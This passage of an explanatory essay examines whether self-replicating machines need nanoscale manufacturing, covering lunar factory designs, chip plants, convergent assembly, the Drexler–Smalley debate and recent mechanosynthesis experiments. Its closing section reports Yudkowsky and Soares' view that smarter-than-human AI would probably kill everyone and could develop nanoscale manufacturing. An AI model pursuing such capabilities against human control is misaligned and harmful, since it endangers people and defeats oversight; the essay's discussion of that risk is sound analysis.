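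Ellery also tries to keep the list of parts from growing. In his slides, he proposes also using motors as flywheels to store energy and vacuum tubes to convert energy, which lowers r in the series above. His list of lunar materials in *Life without organic molecules* has wires of aluminium, nickel or an iron-nickel-cobalt alloy, which avoids the problem with copper. In *Vertical Closure Constraint for Self-replicating Machines* (2024), he judges designs by the ratio of physical output to input, since a machine that could make all its own parts would still fail if it wore out or used up more than it produced.

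The hardware is less advanced than the plan. The motor pictured in the Space.com article *Self-Replicating 3D Printers Could Build Moon Bases, Fight Global Warming* was only partly printed, and *Self Replicating Machines on the Moon* describes the group as working on motors and only "to a lesser extent" on electronics. Ellery (2025), in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, nevertheless counts self-replication among humanity's near-term capabilities. A fully printed motor would be a real advance on RepRap, which had to import all its motors. But one printer would still have to handle metals, magnets, insulation and glass, which other machines would first have to refine.

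### Computer chips

Chips are the hardest parts to make. Their smallest features are nanometres wide, yet they are made in very large factories. Chipmakers coat a silicon wafer with a light-sensitive film, project a pattern onto it through lenses or mirrors, etch the exposed areas or add other atoms to them, and repeat this for each layer. The equipment has to keep out dust, hold the wafer almost perfectly still and supply extremely pure chemicals.

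Friedman, quoted by Freitas and Merkle, observed that making a few ounces of chips takes many tons of equipment, which puts microelectronics at the top of "everyone's list of 'vitamin parts'". Freitas and Merkle estimate that a chipmaking machine of several tons weighs about 35,000 times as much as the chips inside it. At one chip a minute, it would produce its own mass in chips in 24 days. But the machine consists mainly of optics, pumps and vacuum chambers, none of which it can make. To make its own chips, a replicator would need other machines to build the chip plant, and those machines would need parts of their own.

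The NASA team included a chip plant in its seed. *LMF Parts Fabrication Sector* puts the plant at 7 tons, although the team's table of masses allows only 3 tons for electronics. The obstacle was purity rather than the supply of raw materials. Four kilograms of boron would be enough for at least a ton of chips, but the silicon might have to be as much as 99.9999999% pure, and the team had not studied in detail how to purify it on the Moon. The plant was also meant for the chips of 1980, whose features were micrometres wide, more than a hundred times the width of today's. Designers of later machines have often preferred to import their electronics. *Near-Term Self-replicating Probes* (2020) finds that a space probe could in theory copy every one of its systems, but recommends bringing the circuitry, power cables and general electric parts from Earth.

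This supports the chip reading of the nanoengineering claim, but not the cell-like or nanofactory readings, because those are about the tools that do the building. The tools in a chip plant are macroscale machines, so robots that could build and run a copy of the plant would have nanoscale parts without any nanoscale replication.

A chip plant may be so hard to copy that a nanofactory, if one can work, would be the easier route. That would make a nanofactory convenient but not necessary.

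### Simpler electronics

A replicator could also manage without modern chips. Ellery told Space.com that it would be "virtually impossible" to make solid-state electronics on the Moon, and he proposes vacuum tubes, which control a current passing through a vacuum in a sealed case. They need nickel, tungsten, glass and Kovar, an iron-nickel-cobalt alloy. For the controller he would use a neural network, because he expects it to be smaller and easier to print than an ordinary computer. His group has built a trial version that steered a small rover. *Autonomous Restructuring of Asteroids into Rotating Space Stations* (2023) proposes simple mechanical control, an even older technology, because it is easier to manufacture than semiconductors.

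Tubes partly replace a manufacturing problem with a mining problem, because they need tungsten. Tungsten makes up only about 0.36 parts per million of the lunar soil in the NASA team's table. If it were just 0.01% of a machine's mass, then by the formula above, each kilogram of machine would require about 300 kilograms of soil, several times what the team's whole design required. A richer source of tungsten would solve this, but the machine could then replicate only where it had access to that source.

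The greater drawback is in performance. The NASA team estimated that a full description of its factory would take 272 billion bits, or 34 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary memory card. Ellery suggests storing a replicator's data in magnetic core memory, an older technology that uses a small magnetic ring for each bit. The description would then need 272 billion rings, in a factory that otherwise has about a million parts. The team thought its estimates were probably too high, and Freitas and Merkle note that the description of a replicator often takes less than a million bits, but even a million rings would roughly double the number of parts.

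The NASA team put the control program for its acid plant at about 7 million bits, because the plant mostly opens valves and reads sensors in a fixed order. The mobile robots that assemble and repair the factory would need about 4 billion, more than 500 times as much. Crude electronics could plausibly run the furnaces and chemical tanks, but would struggle to control a robot that has to find and mend a broken pipe. A group of robots without chips would need either surroundings as orderly as the auxons' tracks or people directing its repair robots by radio, and with people's help it would no longer be copying itself unaided.

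## Why might nanoscale manufacturing be the likely route even for large machines?

Robots that ran a complete set of ordinary factories could copy themselves without nanoscale tools, but they would need an enormous number of other machines. Freitas, Merkle and Drexler argue that molecule-sized tools would be a better way to build replicators, including large ones. They point to the size of parts, the speed of small tools, the drawback of waiting for a factory to grow and the example of living things. Freitas and Merkle accept that "replicators can be built at either scale", so the argument is about which method people would choose.

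### Parts of the same size

In 1996 Freitas informally proposed the Efficient Replicator Scaling Conjecture. As Freitas and Merkle describe it, a replicator works most efficiently when the parts available to it are about the same size as its own. A robot made of 1-centimetre parts therefore does best with a supply of 1-centimetre parts. If it has only 1-millimetre parts, it must first join about a thousand of them to make each part it needs, and if it has large blocks, it must cut them down. Both take extra time, energy and instructions. Freitas concluded that a replicator that uses atoms or molecules as raw material should have parts of atomic or molecular size.

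A cube 1 centimetre wide can hold 10<sup>21</sup> pieces that are each 1 nanometre wide. A robot arm placing one piece a second would need more than 30 trillion years to fill it.

But this matters only to a machine that starts from loose molecules. The Cornell cubes of 2005 and the Columbia seal of 2026 picked up spare parts identical to their own, which is the best possible case under the conjecture, so molecular tools would not have helped them. Freitas (1999) gives a related reason in *Nanomedicine, Volume I* why ready-made parts are useful. A part may take thousands of operations to make, but a robot can install it in one.

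Ore and soil are harder to classify. Although they consist of atoms, the conjecture doesn't imply that processing them takes atomic-scale tools, because it assumes that a machine handles its feedstock piece by piece, whereas a foundry works in bulk. Pouring molten iron into a 1-centimetre mould puts nearly 10<sup>23</sup> atoms roughly where they should be in one operation. NASA's lunar factory was to cast its parts this way, and existing factories depend on similar bulk processes. The conjecture gives no reason to think these processes are inefficient.

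The claim is also still a conjecture. Freitas and Merkle say only that it seems consistent with Drexler's and Merkle's calculations for proposed nanofactories. At most, it implies that a machine that builds by positioning molecules should use molecule-sized tools. That would support the nanofactory reading if there were a separate reason to build from molecules.

### Why small tools work faster

Speed might be such a reason. Suppose that a robot arm has length L, that its tip moves at speed v, and that each operation requires it to travel k times its own length. One operation then takes

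t = kL / v

If arms of every size move at the same speed, an arm half as long needs half the time for each operation. If an arm one metre long performs one operation a second, an arm one micrometre long would perform a million a second. In *The physical basis of high-throughput atomically precise manufacturing*, Drexler treats this as a general rule for mechanical devices.

Small arms keep their speed advantage even though they handle smaller parts, because the mass of the part and the mass of the arm both shrink with the cube of the length. An arm of any size therefore handles its own mass in the same number of operations, and a smaller arm finishes them sooner. A kilogram of micrometre-long arms could handle a million times as much material per second as a single one-kilogram arm a metre long. Drexler arrives at the same factor.

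A formula that follows from a model by the nanotechnology researcher J. Storrs Hall, in *Architectural Considerations for Self-replicating Manufacturing Systems*, shows why adding more arms of the old size is no substitute. If building a replicator takes s operations, and the replicator has n tools that each perform a operations per second, it copies itself in

g = s / (a × n) seconds

Adding a second arm doubles n. But the copy needs a second arm too, and if this doubles s, the replicator gains nothing. Shrinking the whole machine raises a without changing s or n.

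The weakest part of the derivation is the assumption of constant speed. Rintamaki (2024), in *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems*, a commentary on Drexler's main technical book, rejects the assumption that a machine's behaviour simply scales with its size, because materials acquire unusual properties at the nanoscale. He still expects small machines to run fast, but points out that a million cycles a second and a billion are very different in practice. But even if the micrometre-long arms moved a hundred times more slowly than the metre-long one, they would still handle 10,000 times as much material per kilogram.

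Chemistry could be a more serious limit, because quick movement is of little use if the bonds form slowly. In cells, the speed of a reaction depends very strongly on the energy barrier that the molecules have to cross. Mehta and Kondev (2025), in *What do the fundamental constants of physics tell us about life?*, estimate that a bacterium could double in 10 seconds with a barrier of 0.4 electronvolts, 480 seconds with a barrier of 0.5, and about 3,000 years with a barrier of 1. These figures do not carry over directly to Drexler's machines, which would push molecules together by force instead of waiting for them to collide. The speed argument also assumes that someone can build such tools.

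The factor of a million applies only to the smallest tools, which matters a great deal for large robots. Drexler concedes that in a complete system, the slowest step is joining the largest pieces, and that this takes as long as it does in an ordinary factory. He therefore expects a whole nanofactory's output per unit of mass to be similar to that of final assembly in conventional manufacturing.

Nanoscale manufacturing would still have a large advantage. Final assembly is a small part of the work of making a robot from ore, and most of the machinery in an ordinary supply chain makes materials and parts. If Drexler is right, a nanofactory could do all of this work as fast as an ordinary factory does final assembly.

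### From nanoscale tools to a metre-sized robot

A single nanoscale tool would be too slow to make anything large. Rintamaki calculates that a device placing a million atoms a second would need 10<sup>18</sup> seconds, more than twice the age of the universe, to build an object of 10<sup>24</sup atoms. If made of carbon, that object would weigh about 20 grams. Phoenix (2003), in *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory*, addresses the same problem by proposing a factory made of many small fabricators.

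A designer also can't simply enlarge one molecular assembler, a machine that builds by positioning molecules. Freitas and Merkle list several obstacles to enlarging their own design. A larger assembler handles more molecules in each cycle, so an error becomes more likely, and at some size radiation damage becomes almost certain before the copy is finished. Its volume also grows faster than the area of the walls through which it takes in power and materials. Folding the walls, as in the human gut, would help with supply.

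Freitas's 1999 book shows how many tools a factory would need. He imagines 100 laboratory instruments called scanning probe microscopes building medical robots one micrometre wide, with each instrument placing one atom a second. They would finish about two robots per decade. A line of 300 nanoscale assemblers would make one robot a minute, but would take two million years to make enough robots to fill a cubic centimetre. Freitas prefers to let the assemblers copy themselves first. If each copy took 100 seconds, 48 doublings would take 80 minutes and produce about 3 × 10<sup>14</sup> assemblers. He notes that he has ignored many complications, such as how slowly parts drift through water.

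So nanoengineering also depends partly on replication. A nanofactory needs so many tools that replication is the obvious way to get them. An ordinary factory needs far fewer machines, and people can build those one at a time.

Having enough tools does not yet produce a large robot, because something has to join the tiny products together. Drexler and Merkle's answer is convergent assembly. Freitas and Merkle work through a version in which every stage doubles the size of the product:

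1. A final module joins eight half-metre blocks into a product one metre wide. Assume that this takes 100 seconds.
2. Four half-size modules make those blocks. Each works twice as fast as the final module, so it makes two blocks in 100 seconds, and the four together make eight.
3. Four quarter-size modules feed each of the half-size ones, and they are twice as fast again.
4. The pattern repeats until the blocks are one nanometre wide.

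Each stage makes parts as fast as the next stage uses them. A metre is about 2<sup>30</sup> nanometres, so the system needs 30 stages, and the first contains nearly 3 × 10<sup>17</sup> modules. The first product appears after about 200 seconds, or 300 if each module waits for all eight pieces before it starts. After that, a new one appears every 100 seconds.

In this design, a factory of 16 cubic metres makes products of one cubic metre. If sixteen products could make up another factory, it would copy itself in about 1,600 seconds, or less than half an hour. Freitas and Merkle reach this figure by assuming that the final step takes 100 seconds per product. If it took a day, copying the factory would take 16 days. They also do not explain which machine would join the metre-wide blocks into a factory four metres long. They cite a finding that a system can cope with inaccurate steps by discarding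 faulty pieces at each stage, but also a warning that output may collapse abruptly when too many pieces are faulty.

A nanofactory that built large robots would itself be almost entirely macroscale machinery by volume. The final module takes up half of the factory's volume, the four half-size modules take up a quarter, and so on down. The ten stages whose products are larger than about a millimetre therefore fill 99.9% of the space. The stages that make everything up to a micrometre would supply the parts for the larger machinery, but would occupy only about 15 cubic centimetres, roughly a tablespoon.

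Drexler's own design, published in 1992, is smaller. According to Freitas and Merkle, it has ten stages and weighs about a kilogram. It takes in a solution of small organic molecules and makes a one-kilogram product about 20 centimetres wide in about an hour. It could therefore copy itself in about an hour if it could make all of its own components. NASA's engineers faced the same closure problem. Rintamaki finds the mathematics reasonable but remains sceptical because nobody is close to building a convergent assembly system.

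If convergent assembly works, it supports the nanofactory reading, since the robot need not contain nanoscale tools of its own. Someone could put a small nanofactory inside a robot, making it more like an animal. But Merkle, whom Freitas quotes in the 1999 book, advises against such combinations. His example is a medical nanorobot, which he would rather make in a controlled environment and then move to the patient. He expects separate manufacturing to be better in general, because a device that does everything would be harder to design and less efficient.

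### Does mass determine copying time?

Freitas and Merkle also support the speed argument with data. Freitas and Merkle plot copying time against mass for 126 biological species and nine artificial replicators, mostly proposals, and fit a line to them:

t = 1.78 × 10<sup>7</sup> × M<sup>1/4</sup>

Here t is in seconds and M in kilograms. A replicator with 10,000 times the mass takes ten times as long to copy itself. Freitas and Merkle expect from this fit that replicators a metre or more in size will need months or years to copy themselves unless they use nanoscale manufacturing.

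The table compares the formula with observed or proposed times. The bacterium's time comes from Asimov Press' *Breaking the Speed Limit on Cell Division*, and the others are design estimates.

| Replicator | Mass | Time from the formula | Observed or proposed time |
|---|---|---|---|
| *E. coli* bacterium | about 10<sup>-15</sup> kg | 53 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Drexler's nanofactory | 1 kg | 7 months | 1 hour |
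| Auxon | 20 kg | 14 months | 4.6 months |
| NASA's lunar factory | 100,000 kg | 10 years | 1 year |
| Freitas's space probe | 443,000 kg | 15 years | 54 years |

Freitas and Merkle describe the auxons, the lunar factory and the probe as close to the line, and they probably look close on a chart that covers nearly 20 orders of magnitude in mass. But the formula is wrong by a factor of ten for the lunar factory, the difference between a year and a decade. The entry for the auxons is also questionable, because the replicator is the whole colony, which would weigh far more than 20 kilograms.

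Freitas and Merkle defined the biological times differently for different organisms, using cell division for bacteria, first flowering for trees, and gestation for mammals and birds. A tree's time to first flowering includes its growth to maturity, but gestation leaves out the many years a newborn elephant needs before it can have a calf. With consistent definitions, the line might well be steeper.

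A more basic problem is that the formula uses the mass of the whole replicator, whereas the speed argument concerns the size of its tools. Every species on the chart grows with molecular tools. Bacteria and elephants both make proteins with ribosomes, molecular machines a few tens of nanometres wide, yet elephants still replicate slowly. The biological data therefore cannot show that large machines need nanoscale tools to replicate quickly. If anything, the comparison with the lunar factory suggests the opposite, because the factory uses furnaces and machine tools and is supposed to copy itself ten times as fast as the formula predicts for an organism of that mass.

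Drexler's nanofactory would copy itself about 5,000 times faster than the formula allows for a one-kilogram replicator. Either the formula limits all replicators and the nanofactory is impossible, or designers can beat the formula by that much and it does not show that conventional replicators must be slow. The Lego robot from Johns Hopkins also beat the formula, which gives a copying time of about five weeks even for a one-gram replicator. The robot took 135 seconds because it had so little left to assemble. Freitas and Merkle call this result seemingly anomalous and note that copying time also depends on factors such as the number of parts, the disorder of the raw material and how much of the control happens outside the machine. They say that whether the biological rule applies to machines remains to be investigated.

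Calculations for convergent assembly are a better guide. Freitas and Merkle report Hall's analysis of adding another stage to such a factory. The new stage doubles the factory's width and multiplies its mass by eight but its output by only four, so the factory takes twice as long to produce its own mass. In general, copying time grows with the cube root of mass, a little more steeply than in the fit for living things. Large nanofactories would therefore copy themselves more slowly than small ones, but the small ones would be very fast. If Drexler's one-kilogram design took an hour to copy itself, a 100-ton version would take about 46 hours, compared with the year that NASA planned for a factory of the same mass.

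This rule depends on every stage being a scaled copy of the others. Foresight Institute's *limited expensive nanofactories* argues that a larger factory could have more specialised production lines, so each generation might take less time to build than the one before. The post recognises that the supply of new designs and resources would limit this. The same reasoning applies to ordinary factories, where a specialised machine can be much faster than a general one. A factory's mass alone is therefore a poor guide to how fast it will replicate.

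### The cost of waiting

Freitas and Merkle argue on economic grounds that commercial replicators make sense only at the microscale. In their chart, a macroscale replicator takes between a month and a year to copy itself. A millionfold increase takes 20 doublings, because 2<sup>20</sup> is about a million, so the owner would wait roughly 2 to 20 years. During that time, the owner would have to pay skilled people to operate the machines by remote control, and the finished factory might be obsolete. Venture capitalists usually want their money back within three to five years.

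For comparison, they give a nanoscale replicator a copying time of 1,000 seconds and say that it achieves a millionfold increase in 200,000 seconds, or about two and a half days. The total should be 20,000 seconds, or about five and a half hours, because a millionfold increase takes about twenty doublings. This correction makes the contrast ten times stronger, though few investors would care whether the increase took five hours or two days.

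A millionfold increase would also produce very different amounts of machinery in the two cases. A million assemblers of the size that Freitas sketched in 1999 would weigh less than two billionths of a gram in total. They would need about 56 more doublings to reach 100 tons, the starting mass of NASA's factory. At 1,000 seconds per doubling, that would take less than a day, so the nanoscale machines would still be much faster if that copying time is right. But a millionfold increase in NASA's factory would give 100 million tons of machinery. A company that wanted a thousand factories would need only ten doublings, and could start selling goods well before the last of them.

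The argument about investment returns is weaker than it looks. Freitas and Merkle themselves compare replicators to money earning interest, and a factory that doubles every year returns 100% a year. It would grow a millionfold in about 20 years, while money earning 10% a year would take about 145. An investor who could buy such a factory would have little reason to complain about the wait. The main threats to profit are the operators' wages, much of which better robots could eliminate, and the falling price of the goods as the factories multiply.

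A factory can also start work before it is complete. In the same analysis, Freitas and Merkle calculate the effect of having each finished machine, such as a lathe, immediately help build the rest. If the first half of a copy starts work when it is finished, the original factory becomes 2.25 factories by the end of one cycle instead of 2. If smaller and smaller parts start work as they are finished, the figure approaches 2.718. A millionfold increase then takes about 14 cycles instead of 20, which reduces the estimate of 2 to 20 years to about 1 to 14, even without any improvement in the machines. Some researchers argue that ordinary industry run by robots could double within about a year, which would put its copying time at the top of Freitas and Merkle's range even before such improvements.

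The economic argument holds only if somebody sells a nanofactory that copies itself in hours. Few people will then invest in a replicator that takes a year, which favours the view that large machines would be made by nanoscale manufacturing. Until then, investors must choose between a slow replicator and an ordinary factory, and the ordinary factory has the advantage that it already works.

### Animals and microbes

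Living things are the only replicators known to work from simple materials, and all of them use molecular machinery. They also show that small replicators are fast only partly because of their size.

Cells can copy themselves quickly partly because many of their parts work in parallel. Asimov Press estimates that an *E. coli* cell with a single ribosome would need more than two years to make its proteins. It divides in 20 minutes because it has between 10,000 and 100,000 ribosomes working at once. *Vibrio natriegens* doubles in under ten minutes, but the tuberculosis bacterium needs at least a day. Mehta and Kondev mention microbes that take months to double, and bacteria deep in the sea crust that take years, because their growth is limited by the time needed to gather enough energy. A tiny replicator with poor supplies may therefore copy itself more slowly than NASA's lunar factory.

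In an online forum, a commenter writing as lorentz manifold argues that most organisms also reproduce quickly because they eat materials that other organisms have already made, which for a machine would be like finding usable components lying around everywhere. The commenter estimates that such organisms need about 1 megajoule per kilogram and industrial machinery about 100. The first figure may be too low, since Mehta and Kondev's growth yields correspond to about 10 megajoules per kilogram of dry cell. Their model still supports the general point, because they assume that a cell in a rich broth has to make only about a tenth as many new chemical bonds as one in a plain medium. A nanoscale replicator that had to feed on rock would lose this advantage.

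Large animals grow more slowly than their molecular tools would allow. Asimov Press's figures imply that a fast-dividing human cell takes about 23 hours to divide, though some cancer cells need only 17. An adult has roughly 30 trillion cells, which a single cell could produce in 45 doublings. If every cell kept dividing every 23 hours, a fertilised egg would become an adult-sized mass in about six weeks. People take nearly 20 years because a body also has to form organs, deliver food and oxygen to every cell, and use most of its energy to stay alive.

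A machine could avoid some of these delays, since it would not need a long period of growth and its designers could feed it as fast as they liked. Heat is harder to avoid. According to the same forum comment, small units cool quickly when spread out in water or air, but once they pile up, their heat has to escape through the surface of the pile. By Rintamaki's account, even Drexler's one-kilogram nanofactory would give off 1.1 kilowatts of heat, about as much as a small electric heater.

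Animals show that the cell-like route is possible, but they are poor evidence that large robots would use it. A robot that grew its offspring inside itself would have to carry supply lines and cooling for trillions of tiny tools wherever it went. A fixed nanofactory would also need supply lines and cooling, but the robots it built would not have to carry them.

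## Can nanoscale manufacturing do what the argument needs?

Nobody has yet shown that nanoscale manufacturing can do what the argument needs. In 2026 a laboratory in Ottawa bonded carbon atoms to chosen spots on silicon in 93% of its attempts, but its largest pattern contains only 18 carbon atoms. Living cells copy themselves very well, but from a limited range of materials.

Small tools might be fast enough to make nanofactories the obvious choice for building large robots, but only if somebody can build the tools. The two main routes are dry and wet. In the dry route, called mechanosynthesis, a machine in a vacuum presses molecules together at a chosen place so that they bond there. The wet route relies on proteins or DNA, which bind to matching molecules as they drift in water. The best-known dispute about feasibility was confusing partly because both sides kept switching between the two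 routes.

### The Drexler–Smalley exchange

Richard Smalley, a Rice University chemist with a Nobel Prize for discovering the carbon molecules called fullerenes, began the dispute in September 2001. In his Scientific American article *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots*, he predicted that the nanometre-scale robots Drexler envisaged would "never" arrive. He argued that a robot that builds by picking up atoms would need a finger for every atom near the reaction site to control the reaction. The fingers would not all fit because they are made of atoms too, which he called the "fat fingers" problem. He also argued that an atom would bond to the finger carrying it, so the robot could not reliably let go, which he called the "sticky fingers" problem.

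Drexler replied in 2003 that he had never proposed such fingers. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) reproduces his open letter and the three letters that followed. Drexler's assemblers would hold a reactive molecule and press it against the workpiece. The atoms in the molecule stay bonded to their neighbours, so the assembler doesn't have to grip them one by one. He pointed out that enzymes and ribosomes already work without fingers.

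Smalley argued that an assembler that works like an enzyme needs water and cannot build anything that is unstable in water. Biology does not make silicon crystals, steel, copper, aluminium or titanium, so he asked how such a nanobot could make a radio or a laser. If the assembler works without water, it depends on chemistry that he thought had "eluded us for centuries".

Drexler answered that he did mean dry chemistry. His nanofactories would contain only computers, conveyors and positioning devices, with no enzymes or roaming nanobots. Keeping molecules apart until the right moment would prevent most side reactions, because molecules that never meet cannot react. He expected each device to carry out about a million reliable steps a second. If a reaction gave the wrong product, he said, the designer should change the conditions or choose a different product.

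In his last letter, Smalley agreed that pushing two molecules together would cause a reaction, but thought it would usually be the wrong one. He had seen no convincing argument that more than a very few reactions would work reliably this way.

Drexler and Smalley mainly disagreed about how long that list is, and the exchange did not settle it. The fingers objection fails against the design that Drexler actually proposed. Drexler wrote in 2004 that he knew of no scientist willing to endorse Smalley's claim that controlled synthesis needs water, according to Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology*. But the lack of public support for that claim does not show that many dry reactions work. Drexler had calculations but hardly any experiments, while Smalley was generalising from a kind of chemistry in which nobody holds the molecules in place.

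### The 2006 review

The US Congress asked for an official assessment. In the National Research Council's *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006), a committee found that self-assembly, in which parts come together by random motion, was feasible for making materials and simple devices such as medical sensors. The committee doubted that it could produce very complex objects on its own, because simple self-assembly has no way of correcting errors. If each part goes in correctly with probability p, a product with n parts is perfect with probability

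p<sup>n</sup>

If each part has a 99.9% chance of being right, a product with 1,000 parts comes out right 37% of the time, and one with 10,000 parts about once in 22,000 attempts. Cells and factories avoid this problem by discarding bad parts before the next stage.

The committee reached no verdict on Drexler's nanofactories. It accepted that his arguments use established science, but found few experiments that tested the main ideas. Strong three-dimensional structures might be easy to make with the right tools, but those tools did not exist. The committee said that the range of reactions, error rates, speed and efficiency of such systems could not "be reliably predicted at this time". It compared Drexler's work to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on space travel by rocket. Tsiolkovsky was right, but the first satellite did not reach orbit until 1957.

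The committee recommended funding experiments that could test the theory. In its post *National Academies nanotechnology report calls for experimentation toward molecular manufacturing*, even the Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, called this "quite good" by the standards of earlier reports from Washington.

### Placing atoms in a vacuum

Researchers have moved single atoms with scanning probe microscopes since 1990. Most of the early experiments that the committee reviewed involved metal atoms on very cold metal surfaces, which hold the atoms only weakly. Building a machine part takes strong bonds, and the committee could cite only a few results involving those. In 2004, for example, scientists in Australia put single phosphorus atoms at chosen sites in a silicon crystal.

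CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa, has since made much more progress. Freitas and Merkle are among the co-authors of its papers, so two of the main advocates of nanofactories are now helping to test the chemistry. The company also hopes to sell the technology. Its method, which Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*, reverses the usual microscope. Instead of moving one sharp tip over a flat sample, the researchers move a flat chip over many sharp molecules:

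1. Chemists make tool molecules with three legs and a pair of carbon atoms on top, under a protective iodine atom. They scatter the tools on a silicon surface, where some stand upright.
2. A silicon chip with a flat end, the building site, moves into place above one tool. An electric current through the tool produces an image of the chip.
3. A layer of hydrogen protects the chip. The operators remove two hydrogen atoms where they want the carbon to go.
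4. They strip off the iodine, turn off the voltage and bring the chip closer in steps of 50 trillionths of a metre until the carbon bonds to it.
5. The chip pulls back. The bond between the carbon pair and the tool breaks, and the pair stays on the chip.

In *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026) report 351 such operations at 4 kelvin, just above absolute zero. They built two short carbon chains side by side in four steps.

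| Step | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Place the first carbon pair | 184 of 197 | 93% |
| Place a second pair beside it | 71 of 73 | 97% |
| Lengthen one pair into a four-carbon chain | 45 of 49 | 92% |
| Lengthen the other pair | 27 of 32 | 84% |

Multiplying the four rates gives a 70% chance of finishing this eight-atom structure without a mistake. The 18-atom pattern is an X made of nine separate pairs.

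The company can also remove atoms. Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) found in *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* that on bare silicon, the same tool left its carbon behind only 54% of the time and often pulled out a silicon atom instead. They then made a tool with shorter legs and carbon in place of one germanium atom. It removed a silicon atom in all 163 attempts, 100 of them at 77 kelvin, the temperature of liquid nitrogen. The failure rate could still be as high as about 2%, given the number of attempts. They used this tool to remove about ten atoms in an L shape, and in another test they removed a stray atom left by an earlier step.

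These results refute part of Smalley's case, because a mechanical push in a vacuum, with no enzyme or water, usually made the intended bond. His prediction that the list of workable reactions would be very short has held up better so far. The company can remove hydrogen or silicon, and it can add a carbon pair to silicon or to another carbon pair. The high success rates for carbon depend on preparing the site first. Each tool delivers one carbon pair, after which the operators move to a fresh tool made by ordinary chemistry. For a nanofactory, these tools would be vitamin parts, which have to be supplied from outside.

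*Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, a sceptical review that predates these experiments, says the obstacles to building an assembler may be "entirely insurmountable in practice". The experiments have since shown that the first few reactions are possible, but even Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis*, a commentary that welcomes the results, does not count them as a molecular assembler. Freitas and Merkle's *Nanofactory Roadmap* lists a detailed plan for getting from these reactions to an assembler, a research proposal dated 2008 that they published in 2025.

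### Copying with DNA and proteins

DNA is much easier to work with in bulk. A strand binds to strands with a matching sequence, so a designer can choose sequences that make the strands fold into a particular shape. Billions of copies then form at once in a test tube. In 2023 Feng Zhou, Paul Chaikin and colleagues at New York University described DNA robots about 100 nanometres across that could grip smaller DNA parts, fold them into position and weld them with ultraviolet light. The robots could also copy themselves this way.

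The DNA robots did replicate at the nanoscale, but they resemble the Cornell cubes of 2005 more than a bacterium, because they assembled copies from finished DNA parts that people supplied and could not have made the strands themselves. People also drove each round of copying by changing the temperature and switching the light on and off.

More recent work has focused on making DNA structures larger and easier to produce. Brevix's *MNT Weekly Delta* (2026), a news digest, lists design rules from the University of Texas at Austin for faster folding with fewer failures, and a computational framework for micrometre-sized structures. These advances would help a DNA factory but would not let it build with other materials.

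Proteins can do more kinds of chemistry. The National Research Council's committee described a rotating protein motor that researchers had built into a tiny mechanical device and could stop and restart by adding and removing zinc. It also noted that the protein complex that makes oxygen in plants does not work in ordinary watery surroundings, so Smalley was too strict about water. Closure is still a problem, because although the roughly 55 proteins of a bacterial ribosome will assemble with its RNA in a test tube, other ribosomes had to make those proteins first.

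### From 18 atoms to a motor, a frame and a controller

The smallest useful product for a dry nanofactory might be another arm. Designers following Drexler have sketched a manipulator arm with 2,596 atoms. If someone could build it entirely from carbon pairs, it would take about 1,300 placements. The chance of getting them all right would be practically zero at the 93% success rate of the Ottawa experiments, and 27% at a success rate of 99.9%. Correcting errors along the way would improve the odds, but the microscope would also have to build upwards, and the longest chain so far has four carbon atoms. A nanofactory would need an enormous number of such arms.

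A robot's motor would be harder to make than its frame, because a frame only has to be strong, while a motor needs parts that move against each other and something to carry current or hold a charge. Everything the Ottawa team has built is fixed to a silicon surface. The wet route has working motors, but a single protein motor is far too weak to move a robot's leg. Animal muscle lines up enormous numbers of them, but no engineer has yet done this from scratch.

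Dry methods might first become useful for making the controller, because chips are already made of silicon and gain from having smaller features. Cowie and colleagues mention molecular-scale electronics and quantum devices as possible uses. In 2006 the National Research Council's committee calculated that if chipmakers kept halving their smallest features every five years, they would reach atomic dimensions in about 40 years. But a chip plant that could place atoms would still make only chips, so it would not help a robot build its own legs.

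Some companies are trying to make small mechanisms without placing individual atoms. Atomic Machines, a Californian startup, announced in October 2026 that its "Matter Compiler" builds micromachines with moving parts directly from code. The Vanguard USA's *Atomic Machines exits stealth with $250M and a fast relay* says the details come from the company. The machines' smallest features are a few micrometres wide, or thousands of atoms across. If the system works as described, it slightly weakens the case for nanoengineering, because a robot could get intricate small parts from tools that are not nanoscale.

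### Algae as solar-powered factories

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who warn that smarter-than-human AI would probably kill everyone, think that sceptics of nanoscale manufacturing overlook what biology has already done. In *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, part of the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they point out that algae are self-replicating factories about a micrometre wide that run on sunlight. Many strains double in ten to twenty hours, and one recent strain doubles in just over two hours. Each cell contains ribosomes, which can make almost any protein they are given instructions for.

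They next argue that ribosomes can lead to materials other than protein, because some of the proteins they make are enzymes, and enzymes help to make bone and wood. An AI that understood proteins well enough could therefore design some that build stronger materials, use those materials to make better tools, and eventually build machines that place atoms. In 2003, Drexler had suggested to Smalley a similar path, which starts with molecular machines in solution and uses them to gain more and more control.

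Yudkowsky and Soares give a good reason not to treat living things as the limit of what is possible. They argue that evolution can only build things in small steps, each of which has to be useful. An arm that places atoms is no use until it is finished, so evolution would be unlikely to produce one even if it were fairly easy to make. Evolution also favours proteins that can change gradually, and these are mostly held in shape by forces at least ten times weaker than the bonds in diamond.

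However, it does not show that the path exists. An alga makes more algae, not solar panels or motors. Smalley's reply to Drexler also applies, since cells work in water and make a narrow range of materials. Bone and wood widen that range, but both form in wet tissue, and neither would replace the copper in a motor or the silicon in a chip. Nobody has demonstrated the crucial middle step, in which a protein machine builds something like diamond or silicon by placing its atoms.

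A designer could avoid that step by doing without metal and silicon. Animals have bone for a frame, muscle for motors and nerve cells for control, all made by wet chemistry. A robot built this way would fit the cell-like reading of the nanoengineering claim, and algae and animals are much better evidence for that reading than for a dry nanofactory. But it would be closer to an engineered animal than to what most people mean by a robot, and would probably need food, water and time to grow.

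Yudkowsky and Soares concede that the first smarter-than-human AIs might not be able to develop a technology just because it is physically possible. Their best guess is that these AIs will be able to develop nanoscale manufacturing, because they think the problem mostly requires thinking and do not expect the experiments to take very long.

### How much AI speeds this up

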